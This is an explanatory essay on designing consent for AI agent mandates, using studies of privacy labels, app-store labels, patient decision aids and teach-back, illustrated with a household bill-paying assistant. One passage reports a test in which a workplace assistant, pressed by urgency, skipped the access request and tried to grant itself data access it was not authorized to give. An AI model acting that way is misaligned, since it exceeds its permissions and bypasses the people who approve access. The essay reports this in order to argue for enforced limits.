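A provider can put its lawyers' paragraphs on a separate page so that they don't bury the sentence about moving. A layered notice does this with a short summary that links to fuller detail. A label-style summary is a standard table of key facts, modelled on food nutrition labels. Researchers have tested both on website privacy policies. These resemble an agent's mandate in that a company drafts them, they say what it may do with someone's information, and people usually agree to them without reading them.

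### How a reader moves through each format

A layered notice opens with a one-screen overview under standard headings, but each company writes its own text beneath them. If someone wants to know whether an online shop will phone them with offers and the overview doesn't mention phone calls, they have to follow a link to the full policy and search there.

A privacy label puts each answer in a fixed place. To check whether a company uses contact details for telemarketing, the reader finds the contact details row and reads the cell in the telemarketing column. Cranor's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design, and Cranor (2012) explains the reasoning in *Privacy Tool User Studies*. If every company uses the same layout and wording, people learn where to look and what the terms mean, and they can compare two companies side by side. The label is brief and links to more detail.

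### Finding a fact on request

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave 749 internet users one privacy policy each and asked them multiple-choice questions about it. The policies came from six companies, all renamed "Acme". Participants read either the original prose, a layered version, or a report from Privacy Finder, a tool that turned a company's machine-readable privacy statement into standard bullet points. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "does not say", so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

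Across all formats, 91 percent correctly answered whether the site used cookies, and the word "cookies" appeared in both the question and most of the policies. Only 46 percent correctly answered whether the company could use their phone number for telemarketing, a question that usually required combining information from several passages. The table shows the share of correct answers about telemarketing for each of the three companies that had policies in every format.

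| Company | Full policy | Layered notice | Privacy Finder report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 41% | 16% | 67% |
| IBM | 42% | 33% | 82% |
| O'Reilly | 26% | 34% | 55% |

The layered notice did worst for Microsoft and IBM. For O'Reilly it did better than the full policy but worse than the Privacy Finder report. Readers of layered notices took 5.7 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for the full policies. McDonald and colleagues infer that few readers of layered notices went beyond the first page. Some of these readers' wrong answers were arguably right, because someone who saw nothing about phone calls in the summary and chose "does not say" described the summary accurately. When the researchers counted that answer as correct, the difference between formats on the phone question was no longer statistically significant. But readers of layered notices also did worse on the easy cookie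 question, which 78 percent answered correctly, and the change in scoring made no difference there.

Layered notices worked well when the answer was in the short layer. When people were asked whether the company linked to a form for leaving its email marketing list, 92 percent of those with O'Reilly's layered notice answered correctly. Microsoft's layered notice also had such a link but called it only "our Web form", and 18 percent answered correctly. Readers still rated layered notices slightly easier to understand than the other formats. In a mandate, anything the principal needs to know must therefore be in the first layer, because a link to it may be little better than leaving it out.

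Labels did better in a later experiment by Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010), whose design Kafalı (2017) outlines in *Usable Privacy*. Online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read policies from Microsoft, IBM, Target and Disney with the names removed. The researchers compared the full text and a layered notice with three standardized versions: a table, a shorter table and a short text. Some tasks needed only one row or column of the table, others required combining information on how a company used and shared data, and others required comparing two companies. The 764 participants found information faster and more accurately with the standardized formats. One of these was plain text, so the consistent wording may have mattered as much as the table layout.

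A standard format should help most when people compare companies, but a principal approving a mandate usually sees only one. The benefit for AI agents would therefore depend partly on providers agreeing on the same label.

### Noticing a term and acting on it

In both experiments, a question told people what to look for. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested disclosures without such a question. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they set up an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, each person saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of the same privacy disclosure. The versions differed in how many recommended techniques they used, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font.

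The techniques had little or no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they expected to have. The clearest version stated that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. Both the people who saw the policy and those who saw a blank screen were happy with it. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, so the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting data, to make the result more credible.

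Even close reading may not be enough. The same article describes an experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler, who showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit excerpts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. The wording made no measurable difference, although participants appeared to have read it carefully. Many in both groups thought they had authorized practices they found highly intrusive. Strahilevitz suggests that ordinary readers combine a policy with what they already believe companies are allowed to do. Someone who believes that an assistant will check before committing them to anything could likewise read that belief into its mandate.

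In a more recent experiment, reported in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found clear benefits from better wording. They asked 300 people to accept or reject 36 privacy policies for imaginary apps. Each screen named five "red flags", such as use of the phone's location. Rejecting a policy left a participant with a 50 percent chance of winning $8. Accepting it could raise that chance if the policy had at most two red flags, or lower it if there were more. The policies covered either the five relevant points alone or those five plus ten irrelevant ones, in short separate lines or in legalistic paragraphs.

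People decided best when the text was short and covered only the relevant points. Ten irrelevant points did more damage than legalistic wording, and the two caused different mistakes. Irrelevant points led people to reject more good policies, while legalistic wording led them to accept more bad ones. Half the policies were good, so the overall accuracy was:

accuracy = ½ × (share of good policies accepted) + ½ × (share of bad policies rejected)

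This average can hide which kind of mistake people make, and that matters a great deal for a mandate. Suppose one format leads people to accept 90 percent of good mandates and reject 50 percent of bad ones, while a second leads them to accept 50 percent of good mandates and reject 90 percent of bad ones. Both have an accuracy of 70 percent. The second format leads some households to refuse a useful assistant, but the first leads many more households to accept one they should have refused. Bucher and colleagues found that raising the stakes did not reliably prevent wrongful acceptances and reduced them much less than it reduced wrongful rejections.

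The experiments differ in ways that partly reconcile their results. Bucher and colleagues told people which terms mattered, paid them for good decisions and made them scroll to the end of each policy. Ben-Shahar and Chilton did none of this, and their participants had come to fill in a survey. Clear text seems to help people who are already looking for something, but it may not prompt others to start looking. A household approving an assistant is closer to the survey situation, since it wants its bills paid and nobody has told it which terms to watch for.

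Timing also affects whether people act on what they read. Cranor describes a study in which 20 people in a laboratory and 378 online chose apps for a friend from a simulated app store. When privacy information was on the app's own page, most chose apps that asked for fewer permissions, other things being equal. A label influenced them more than a plain list of permissions, though well-known brands and star ratings mattered more than either. In Google's store at the time, permissions appeared only after the user pressed the download button, and users mostly ignored them. A mandate label would probably help a household more while it is choosing an assistant than after it has linked its bank account.

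### App-store labels in practice

In December 2020, Apple introduced App Store privacy labels, which resemble the Carnegie Mellon design and are filled in by developers themselves. Balash, Ali and Wu (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, tracked more than 1.6 million apps almost weekly from July 2021 to October 2022. Nearly two years after the launch, 70.1 percent had a label. Developers almost never changed a label once they had created it, and when they did, they more often added data collection than removed it. An old label may therefore no longer match what the app does.

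Labels can also be wrong from the start. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data flows in the apps' code and found labels that did not match. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data, which gives developers a reason to leave things out. It also cites evidence that developers who had to add a label to release an update probably under-reported. An AI provider that wrote its own mandate label would have the same incentive to leave things out.

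Accurate labels can still confuse people. *Honesty is the Best Policy* summarizes an interview study in which most users found Apple's privacy labels helpful but misunderstood parts of them because of unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) compared Apple's labels with Google's and also found that users of both had difficulty understanding them.

Few people will read any detail placed behind a link. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a browsing study of over 90,000 American households, in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened a licence agreement. Other estimates for online terms and privacy policies go up to about 20 percent. Some people may avoid these details on purpose. In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, Svirsky found that some people whose choices show they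 value privacy also avoid learning whether they are about to lose it.

### Machine-readable mandates

A mandate label could be more reliable than an app-store label if software generated it from the permissions the agent actually has. Many programs already request access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. The person approves certain permissions, and the program receives a digital access token that carries them. These permissions are often broad, such as "read email". With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a request can be limited to one action on one resource. For the household, a request could in effect be "pay the water company, at most $400, by Friday".

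A precise permission protects the principal only if the system receiving the request enforces it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a workplace assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the person in charge was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though no one had told it to. The article's remedy is for the application to refuse such an attempt, however urgent or persuasive the reason. In the household's case, the bank should reject a payment of $401.

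Agent payments have similar records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, described two kinds of signed mandate for shoppers. A cart mandate approves specific items at a specific price, while an intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as a price limit, for purchases made while the shopper is away. In Europe, people will be able to carry similar proof in an official digital identity wallet. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, gives the example of a certificate, which a merchant could check online, stating that one party may spend up to €100 on behalf of another. She explains that under most European civil law, a deal beyond the agent's authority generally does not bind the principal unless the merchant had good reason to think the agent was authorized. A limit the merchant can see therefore protects the principal better than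 one stored only in the assistant's settings.

These records mostly cover what an agent may do, but the terms it accepts matter too. According to PYMNTS, the Legal Context Protocol records which terms a merchant offered and which the agent accepted, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. If suppliers published their terms in this form, an assistant could show the user an exit fee before the contract is signed.

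A label could take the assistant's powers, limits and expiry date directly from such records, so that changing a permission would also change the label. It should probably have no space for the provider's comments. Privacy Finder allowed companies to add comments, and in Microsoft's report, the company's comment that it did not currently support telemarketing appeared directly above an automatic statement that it might use people's information for that purpose. A label could also distinguish limits that the bank enforces from those that depend on the assistant following instructions.

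### A label for the household-bills mandate

In *User Consent Best Practices in the Age of AI Agents*, a guide from a company that sells access-control software, Trojanowski says a consent screen should show which program is asking, what it wants access to, what it could read, what it could change and for how long. The list leaves out what happens if the principal later changes their mind, so the label below, an untested worked example, adds this.

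| Heading | Entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Pay your bills. Sign contracts with suppliers. | Your bank, for payments. Only the assistant's software, for contracts. |
| Limits | $400 for each bill and $2,000 a month. Contracts of up to 12 months, with **no limit on their total cost**. | Your bank, for payments. Only the assistant's software, for contracts. |
| What it can see | All your email, including letters about your health or your children. Your bank account. | Your email provider and your bank. |
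| How long it lasts | **No end date.** It continues until you stop it. | Nothing. |
| What you can't undo | Contracts it has signed continue after you stop it. **Leaving one early may cost you a fee.** | The supplier's terms. |
| How to stop it | Press "Stop assistant" below. Check for unpaid bills and signed contracts. | Your bank and email provider, once they cancel its access. |

The third column assumes that the bank can enforce both payment limits. If it can't, the entry has to change to show the household that its $2,000 cap is only an instruction to the assistant.

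Filling in the table also exposes gaps in the mandate. The mandate has no end date, which someone reading "up to $400 each and $2,000 a month" might not notice. The household could add one or arrange to renew the mandate regularly. The mandate also doesn't limit the total cost of contracts.

"Stop" needs a careful definition. Trojanowski explains that cancelling consent prevents a program from obtaining new access tokens and should ideally cancel its current ones too. Otherwise, the assistant could keep its access until those tokens expire. The button also needs a plain name. In 48 interviews that Cranor summarizes, nobody realized that clicking the icon on targeted advertisements led to an opt-out page.

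The label cannot replace the full terms. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues that no short notice, label or icon has proved a satisfactory substitute for a complete description of what an organization does with data. A family disputing an exit fee would need the exact wording, as would a journalist or regulator checking whether the label is accurate. The full terms should therefore remain available beneath the label, though designers should assume that almost nobody will read them before consenting.

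### What the label cannot state

Suppose the assistant finds two electricity tariffs, one that costs $1,180 a year with no exit fee and another that costs $1,120 with a $150 exit fee. The assistant has been asked to save money, so it chooses the second. The family moves out in month five, when it has saved only $25 and must pay the $150 fee. The label was accurate and the assistant followed every line of it. The family would have chosen the first tariff, but the label has no row for how the assistant weighs a lower price against the freedom to leave.

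PYMNTS gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The customer has approved a budget, but the agent still chooses the airline, may accept a nonrefundable fare and can add travel insurance. A summary of the mandate can't list most of the agent's choices the way a food label lists what is in a packet, because the agent hasn't made them yet when the principal approves the mandate.

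A household can turn some of this discretion into limits. "Ask before signing any contract with an exit fee" could go in the second row, and software could enforce it if suppliers published their fees in a standard form. But people can only write rules for choices they foresee, and every rule makes the label longer. Bucher and colleagues' results suggest that including rules irrelevant to a household could lead it to reject an assistant that would have suited it.

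Examples may convey discretion better than rules. The label could include the line "It may switch you to a cheaper tariff that has an exit fee, without asking". But readers might take two or three examples for a complete list, and the provider would have an incentive to choose flattering ones. A provider could also publish its assistant's record, such as how many households out of a hundred it moved to a new supplier in the past year and how many of those later paid to leave. This would give a family some idea of what to expect, but only while the assistant kept behaving the same way. If the provider replaced the underlying AI model, the assistant might weigh fees and prices differently even though every entry in the table above stayed the same.

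## Decision aids for choosing how much to hand over

A label describes a single mandate, which the household can take or leave. The family in the last example would have paid $60 more a year for a tariff with no exit fee, but nobody showed them both tariffs and asked. For choices like this, medicine uses decision aids, which can be booklets, videos or websites. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* (Krassuski, Vennedey and colleagues, 2019) explains that aids suit decisions with several reasonable options, none clearly best, whose benefits and harms people value differently. Deciding how much household paperwork to hand to an assistant seems to fit that description.

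### The parts of a decision aid

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke more likely. Blood thinners reduce that risk but make serious bleeding more likely. A decision aid for a patient with this condition starts by presenting the choice of whether to take a blood thinner and which one. A patient who leaves a clinic with a prescription may never notice that there was a choice, just as someone setting up an AI assistant may notice only the "Allow" button.

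The aid then lists every option, including taking nothing, with the chances of benefit and harm for each. In an invented example, out of 100 similar patients, 10 might have a stroke within two years without the drug and 4 with it, while 1 might have a serious bleed without it and 3 with it. The patient can compare these figures directly because they all refer to the same 100 people over the same two years. "The drug cuts the risk of stroke by 60 percent" would also be accurate, but it leaves out that 90 of the 100 would have had no stroke anyway.

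The last part is values clarification, in which the patient considers how much each benefit and harm matters. Someone who nursed a parent after a stroke may accept a higher risk of bleeding than a carpenter who often cuts his hands. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* (van Weert, van Munster and colleagues, 2016) reviewed four aids for atrial fibrillation. At least three gave people a more accurate idea of their risks.

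### International quality standards

A badly made aid can push people towards a choice that is wrong for them, so researchers, clinicians and patients have agreed on the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports the first update since 2013. In two rounds, 202 people from 26 countries voted on the update. Version 5.0 has seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that are essential for avoiding biased decisions, and 54 that are desirable.

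*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for qualifying as a patient decision aid. An aid must describe the health condition, state the decision, identify whom it is for, list the options (including doing nothing, where relevant), and describe their good and bad features. It must also either get patients to think about which features matter most to them or describe what living with the consequences is like.

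Balance is one of the essential criteria. The aid must present good and bad features neutrally and completely, without directing the reader to an option. Several desirable criteria make this more concrete and limit steering through framing, such as showing the options side by side and giving both survival and death rates. Developers should also show that undecided patients found the aid balanced. Undecided patients are sensible judges because people who have already decided may see a fair account of the alternative as biased.

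The rules on funding are weaker. An aid must state who paid for it, but it is only desirable that the funder has nothing to gain from the patient's choice. An AI provider that earned more when customers delegated more could write its own aid and meet the requirement by stating that it had paid for it. A stricter rule would make sense for AI agents, because the provider will often be the only party with a reason to write an aid.

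Including probabilities is also desirable rather than essential, and only "if reliable estimates are available". In the latest update, describing the uncertainty around them went from essential to desirable. A tool can therefore count as a decision aid without containing any numbers, which is important for AI agents.

### What 209 trials found

The main evidence comes from *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a systematic review published by the health research organization Cochrane. It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement.

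| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
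| Feeling uninformed (out of 100) | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 |
| Regret (out of 100) | 1.23 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 |
| Consultation, with the aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.79 to 2.20 longer | 8 |
| Consultation, with the aid used beforehand | 2.97 minutes shorter | 7.84 shorter to 1.90 longer | 5 |

These results are much more consistent than those for simplified consent forms. One reason may be that a simplified form replaces another text on the same subject, while an aid often adds information that the comparison group never received. In the review, "usual care" could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, information on another topic or nothing at all. The 12-point gain therefore doesn't show that an aid works better than a good leaflet. This matters less for AI agents, where usual care is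 a line or two of text above a button.

Decision aids teach less to people who already know a lot. In one trial that Krassuski and colleagues reviewed, 150 women with a gene mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer received either an aid or usual care. Three months later, both groups scored 89.9 out of 100 on knowledge. The average gain in knowledge has also shrunk as trials have accumulated, from 19 points in an early edition of the Cochrane review, based on seven trials, to 13.34 in the 2014 edition and 11.90 now. The first few trials of an aid for AI delegation could easily show too large a gain as well.

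The result on values is the most relevant to delegation and also the least certain. Researchers often count a choice as matching a person's values if the person passes a knowledge test and acts in line with their attitude, for example by declining a screening test they oppose. Six of the 13 trials that reported such matches in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* used one questionnaire of this kind. Because the measure includes knowledge, an aid can increase the number of matches by teaching people more, even if their choices fit their attitudes no better. Some of the 1.75 may therefore be the knowledge gain counted a second time.

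When informed choice is measured without a knowledge test, decision aids may have little room to improve it. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that compared women's choices with their values. In that study, 94.2 percent of women who used the aid made choices consistent with their values, compared with 92.7 percent of those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, conclude that researchers still don't agree on how to define or measure an informed choice.

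The reviewers rated the certainty of the values result as moderate and most of the others in the table as high. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a plain-language summary, explains that only a small share of the trials supplied data on it. This may be changing slowly. *Are We Improving?* examined 49 newer trials and found that 12 had measured whether choices matched values.

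The reviewers also rated each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. They rated 34 of the 209 trials high risk on at least one item. The other 175 were not necessarily sound, because many papers left out details the reviewers needed. In 161 trials, they could not tell whether the researchers had kept participants and staff from knowing who was in which group, which is hard to do when only one group gets a booklet. Krassuski and colleagues were stricter on this point. They assessed four trials and rated three as high risk, largely because patients who knew their group were reporting their own outcomes.

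Knowing that they received the special booklet could well lead people to say they feel better informed. It is less likely to help them answer a factual question, so the knowledge result is more trustworthy than the results about feelings. The reviewers also could not tell whether researchers had left out unfavourable outcomes in 100 of the 209 trials. This is a particular worry for the values result, which rests on only 21 trials.

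The lack of any difference in regret is harder to interpret. Aids don't leave people second-guessing themselves, which is reassuring, but if more people were choosing what suited them, we might expect less regret. Regret may take time to develop, since one trial of a values exercise for men with prostate cancer found a reduction only after a year. Similarly, a household might not regret how much it handed over to its assistant until it moves house.

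Aids also seem to help most before people have made up their minds. Among 214 women with the same kind of gene mutation, those undecided at the start had about three times the odds of reaching a decision if they received an aid. The aid made no clear difference to those who had already decided. As with a label, a household should therefore see an aid before it picks an assistant.

### Working out what matters

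Every decision aid helps people clarify their values to some extent, if only by describing the options well enough for people to imagine them. Some also include an explicit exercise for this purpose. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed trials of 43 such exercises. Depending on the exercise, patients ranked the features of each option, marked which pros and cons mattered to them, divided a budget of points among the features, or discussed the features with someone.

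Compared with no explicit exercise, these methods reduced the share of people who chose against their own stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). People also felt slightly less conflicted (standardized mean difference −0.20). Much of this evidence comes from people making hypothetical decisions, and the trials often didn't check whether people's stated values were informed.

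The most successful exercises used multicriteria decision analysis, in which the patient rates how much each feature matters and a formula calculates how well each option fits those ratings. Witteman and colleagues point out that this success may be partly circular. The exercise shows people which option fits their ratings, and researchers then count a choice as a success if it fits the person's stated values. Someone who simply followed the recommendation would look the same as someone who had thought hard about the choice. The designers also usually choose the features in advance, so if "freedom to leave" isn't on the list, the formula can't take it into account.

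Feeling clear about one's values is not a reliable sign of choosing in line with them. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that adjusts its questions to the person's earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between values and choices, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted.

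Discussion did not produce strong results overall, but it helped in one large trial. Kennedy and colleagues (2002) studied 894 women choosing a treatment for heavy periods. Those who talked through what mattered to them were less likely to have invasive treatment and were more satisfied, while information alone did not affect treatment choices. Similarly, a household might read an accurate label and tap "Allow" anyway, unless something prompts it to think about its plans for the spring.

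### Why aids are little used

A Cochrane news item with the same title as the Cochrane review reports that more than 90 clinical guidelines refer to the review, but that putting decision aids into practice remains a challenge. *Wilfully out of sight?*, a review of cancer-related aids, also contrasts the evidence for them with their limited use.

Time is one plausible reason. Even an extra minute and a half adds up over a day of appointments, and it may feel longer to clinicians than it is. In the trial by Kennedy and colleagues, clinicians were more likely to describe consultations as longer than usual when the women had done the exercise. Another is that some patients would rather leave medical decisions to their clinician. Van Weert and colleagues note that these patients are usually older and less educated, and that most people want to be involved. Older people also tend to prefer fewer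 options, yet only one of the 17 aids in that review was designed specifically for them.

An app could show an aid to every new user without taking up a clinician's time. But the provider would lose some sign-ups, and users who want an assistant to save them time may resent a ten-minute exercise. They would also work through it alone, whereas medical aids are meant to supplement a conversation with a clinician. The aid should at least let people choose to hand over everything.

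### Four ways to handle the household's bills

None of the 209 trials was about AI agents, so the aid below is only a sketch of how the method could apply. It starts with the decision: "How much of the work of paying our bills and choosing our suppliers should the assistant do?" The times are invented, and the other entries are reasoned guesses.

| | Do it yourself | Assistant drafts | Assistant acts after approval | Assistant acts alone |
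|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your time each month | 3 hours | 1 hour | 20 minutes | Almost none |
| Errors | Your own, such as late payments and cheaper tariffs you never looked for | The assistant's, unless you spot them in the draft | The assistant's, and you may stop reading its requests | The assistant's, which you may first see on a bank statement |
| Reversibility | You can stop before you pay or sign | You can stop before you pay or sign | You can stop it, but only if you read the request | Payments and contracts may be final before you hear of them |
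| Loss of skill | None | Some, because you see every bill but stop comparing suppliers | More, because you see only what each request shows | Most, because you may forget what you pay and to whom |

Drafting and acting after approval look similar but give the assistant different powers. An assistant that drafts only needs to read the bills, and the household makes each payment itself. An assistant that acts after approval can already make payments, and the household's click is the only safeguard. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so that click is weak protection when a contract has an exit fee.

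Loss of skill takes the longest to notice. After two years of leaving everything to the assistant, a family may no longer know which tariffs are reasonable. That makes it harder to check the assistant's work or to go back to doing it by hand if the provider raises its price. The aid should mention that "do it yourself" may therefore be less realistic later than on the first day.

The table is also incomplete by IPDAS standards. Most banks can pay regular bills automatically without AI, which saves much of the time without giving anyone access to the household's email. A provider writing its own aid would have a strong incentive to leave this option out. A household can also choose differently for different tasks, such as letting the assistant pay bills on its own but only draft contracts. This keeps most of the time savings and avoids most of the commitments that are hard to undo.

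A values exercise could come next. Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 10, letting the assistant act alone scores 10 for time saved and 2 for reversibility, while drafting scores 6 and 9. The household divides 100 points between the two features, and the formula is:

fit = (share of points for time × time score) + (share of points for reversibility × reversibility score)

A busy couple with no plans to move gives 80 points to time and 20 to reversibility. Acting alone gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and drafting gets 6.6. The family that may move in the spring gives 30 points to time and 70 to reversibility, so acting alone gets 4.4 and drafting gets 8.1. The exercise is meant to show how the same facts can lead to opposite choices. It works only if the family realizes that moving makes reversibility important, so the aid should describe what it is like to pay an exit fee in month five before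 the family assigns any points.

A decision aid for AI agents should probably spend more words on the consequences of delegating than on how the software works. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88 percent of patients wanted to know how an operation would affect their activities in the short term, while 62 percent wanted the technical details.

### Missing error rates

The row for errors is the hardest to fill in. The figures in a medical aid come from studies that followed many patients, and a drug that prevented strokes last year will very probably do so next year. An aid for AI delegation needs figures on how often a particular assistant makes mistakes with household bills, and these are scarce. A score on a test of programming or web browsing is weak evidence of whether an assistant will notice a $120 overcharge from the water company.

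A small calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose the household pays 12 bills a month, would catch half of the assistant's mistakes if it checked drafts, and loses $60 on average for each mistake that gets through. Letting the assistant act alone then costs more than drafting by:

extra monthly loss = 12 × error rate × 0.5 × $60 = $360 × error rate

Acting alone also saves an extra hour a month, which the household values at $20. The extra loss is $7.20 at an error rate of 2 percent and $36 at 10 percent, so acting alone is worth it only at the lower rate. The two options break even at about 5.6 percent, but the household doesn't know whether its assistant's error rate is above or below that.

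The household could estimate the assistant's error rate from its record. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if an assistant handles *n* bills without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. To be reasonably confident that the rate is under 5.6 percent, the household would need about 54 bills in a row without a mistake, which would take four and a half months. This method is impractical for rare but serious mistakes. Showing that the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice less than once in 1,000 bills would take 3,000 bills without such a payment, or more than 20 years.

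A provider with 10,000 such households would handle that many bills in a day. Its records would show what the assistant paid, but someone would still have to check a sample of bills to find out whether it should have paid them. The average across households could also mislead a household with unusual suppliers.

Even good figures would go out of date as soon as the provider replaced the underlying model. IPDAS requires a publication date and information about how the developers will update the aid, but its voters rejected a proposed criterion that aids give an expiry date. An aid for an AI agent probably needs an expiry date tied to the model version that produced the figures.

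Until such figures exist, a decision aid can state that the error rate is unknown and still meet the IPDAS criteria. This uncertainty is also a reason to start with drafts. The household can count the mistakes it corrects before it lets the assistant make payments, though the count will leave out any mistakes it overlooks. If the provider changes the model in month three, the household has to start counting again, and it will know to do so only if the provider tells it about the change.

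## Teach-back: asking people to explain it in their own words

A family can read an accurate label and work through a decision aid, and still believe that switching off the assistant cancels the electricity contract. Neither tool includes a way to detect this mistake, so the family may discover it only when they move. Teach-back can catch it earlier, because the person has to explain the information in their own words. Clinicians use teach-back mainly when they send patients home, prescribe medicines or teach people to manage a long-term illness. Fewer trials have tested it for consent.

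### The loop, step by step

Suppose a member of the provider's staff phones the household before the bills mandate takes effect. She explains the mandate one part at a time, starting with contracts. She says the assistant can sign up with suppliers for up to 12 months, and that some suppliers charge a fee for leaving early.

She then tells the father she wants to check whether she explained this clearly, and asks how he would describe it to his partner. He says the assistant can commit them for a year at most, but they can switch it off whenever they like. Both statements are true, but together they suggest he thinks switching off the assistant also ends the contract.

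She explains it differently this time, since he drew the wrong conclusion from her first sentences and repeating them probably wouldn't help. She says the contract is between the family and the electricity company, just as if he had signed it himself, so it continues even if they stop using the assistant. Then she asks him to describe it again. This time he says that if they moved in May, they might have to pay the company to end the contract. She goes on to the spending limits.

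*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) uses a definition of teach-back that includes both explaining again and checking again. A clinician who hears a mistake, corrects it and moves on doesn't know whether the correction worked any better than the original explanation. In a version for practical skills, called show-back, the person demonstrates what they have learned, such as how to measure a dose of medicine. The household could do the same by finding the "Stop assistant" button and the list of contracts already signed.

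Advice on when to stop is less precise. *Teach-Back*, guidance from the medical liability insurer Coverys, tells staff to rephrase their explanation rather than repeat it, and to continue until they are comfortable that the patient understands. If several tries fail, they can include a family member, take a break or ask a colleague to explain.

Repeated rounds raise the pass rate almost automatically. If each round worked for 60 percent of the people who still had a gap, the share who had passed after *n* rounds would be:

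share passed = 1 − 0.4ⁿ

That gives 60 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 94 percent after three. Real figures would probably rise more slowly, because people who have failed twice are likely to find the subject harder. But any loop that continues until people pass will end with nearly everyone passing, so a high final pass rate is weak evidence of learning, and checking whether people learned requires asking them again later.

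### Quizzes and "Do you understand?"

Most clinicians who check understanding do so by asking patients whether they understand. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019) points out that patients often just say yes. *Tool*, a guidance page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains that some patients wrongly think they understand and others are embarrassed to admit that they don't. People can tick a box marked "I have read and understood the above" without understanding it, for the same two reasons.

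Test/feedback is closer to teach-back. The person answers set questions about the information, and someone corrects the wrong answers. The method is consistent and cheap to run because everyone gets the same questions and a computer can mark them. But a quiz only reveals the misunderstandings its author thought of. The father would correctly answer "true" to "The assistant can sign contracts of up to 12 months", and his mistake about switching it off would stay hidden unless another question covered it. With true-or-false questions, anyone told that "true" was wrong can also get full marks on the next try without understanding why. An open explanation can reveal a mistake nobody foresaw, though someone then has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

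The two methods also treat a wrong answer differently. Teach-back is meant to test the explanation, not the person. AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings* describes the goal as making sure the clinician has explained things clearly. That is why the staff member on the phone said she was checking her own explanation, and why the father's mistake meant more work for her but did not count against him. A provider that took this seriously would record which points households most often got wrong and rewrite those parts of the mandate.

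Physicians sometimes worry that patients will find teach-back demeaning. An article from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) cites a study in which 100 patients watched one video of a physician using teach-back and another of a physician asking "Do you understand?" The patients strongly preferred teach-back. This is only mild reassurance, because watching someone else answer is more comfortable than answering yourself.

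### Trials with consent

The older evidence comes from research consent, and it is limited. Nishimura and colleagues found only three test/feedback interventions in randomized trials up to 2010. In a trial by Taub and colleagues (1983) with 100 older volunteers, people in one group repeated a knowledge quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong. They scored 89 percent on understanding, against 69 percent in the comparison group. The 20-point gain is large, but some of it may have come from learning the answers, since the treatment was practice at a quiz.

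Eyler and colleagues (2004) tested the other two interventions on people with mental illness. Staff read out the consent information and stopped to ask scripted questions. In one version they waited for the patient's answer before giving the correct one, and in the other they gave it immediately. Scores were 67 percent and 68 percent, compared with 57 percent for the usual process. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 32 and 24 participants. A real gain of ten points would matter. Patients who only heard the answers did as well as those who had to produce them, so there is no sign that answering helped, though an effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

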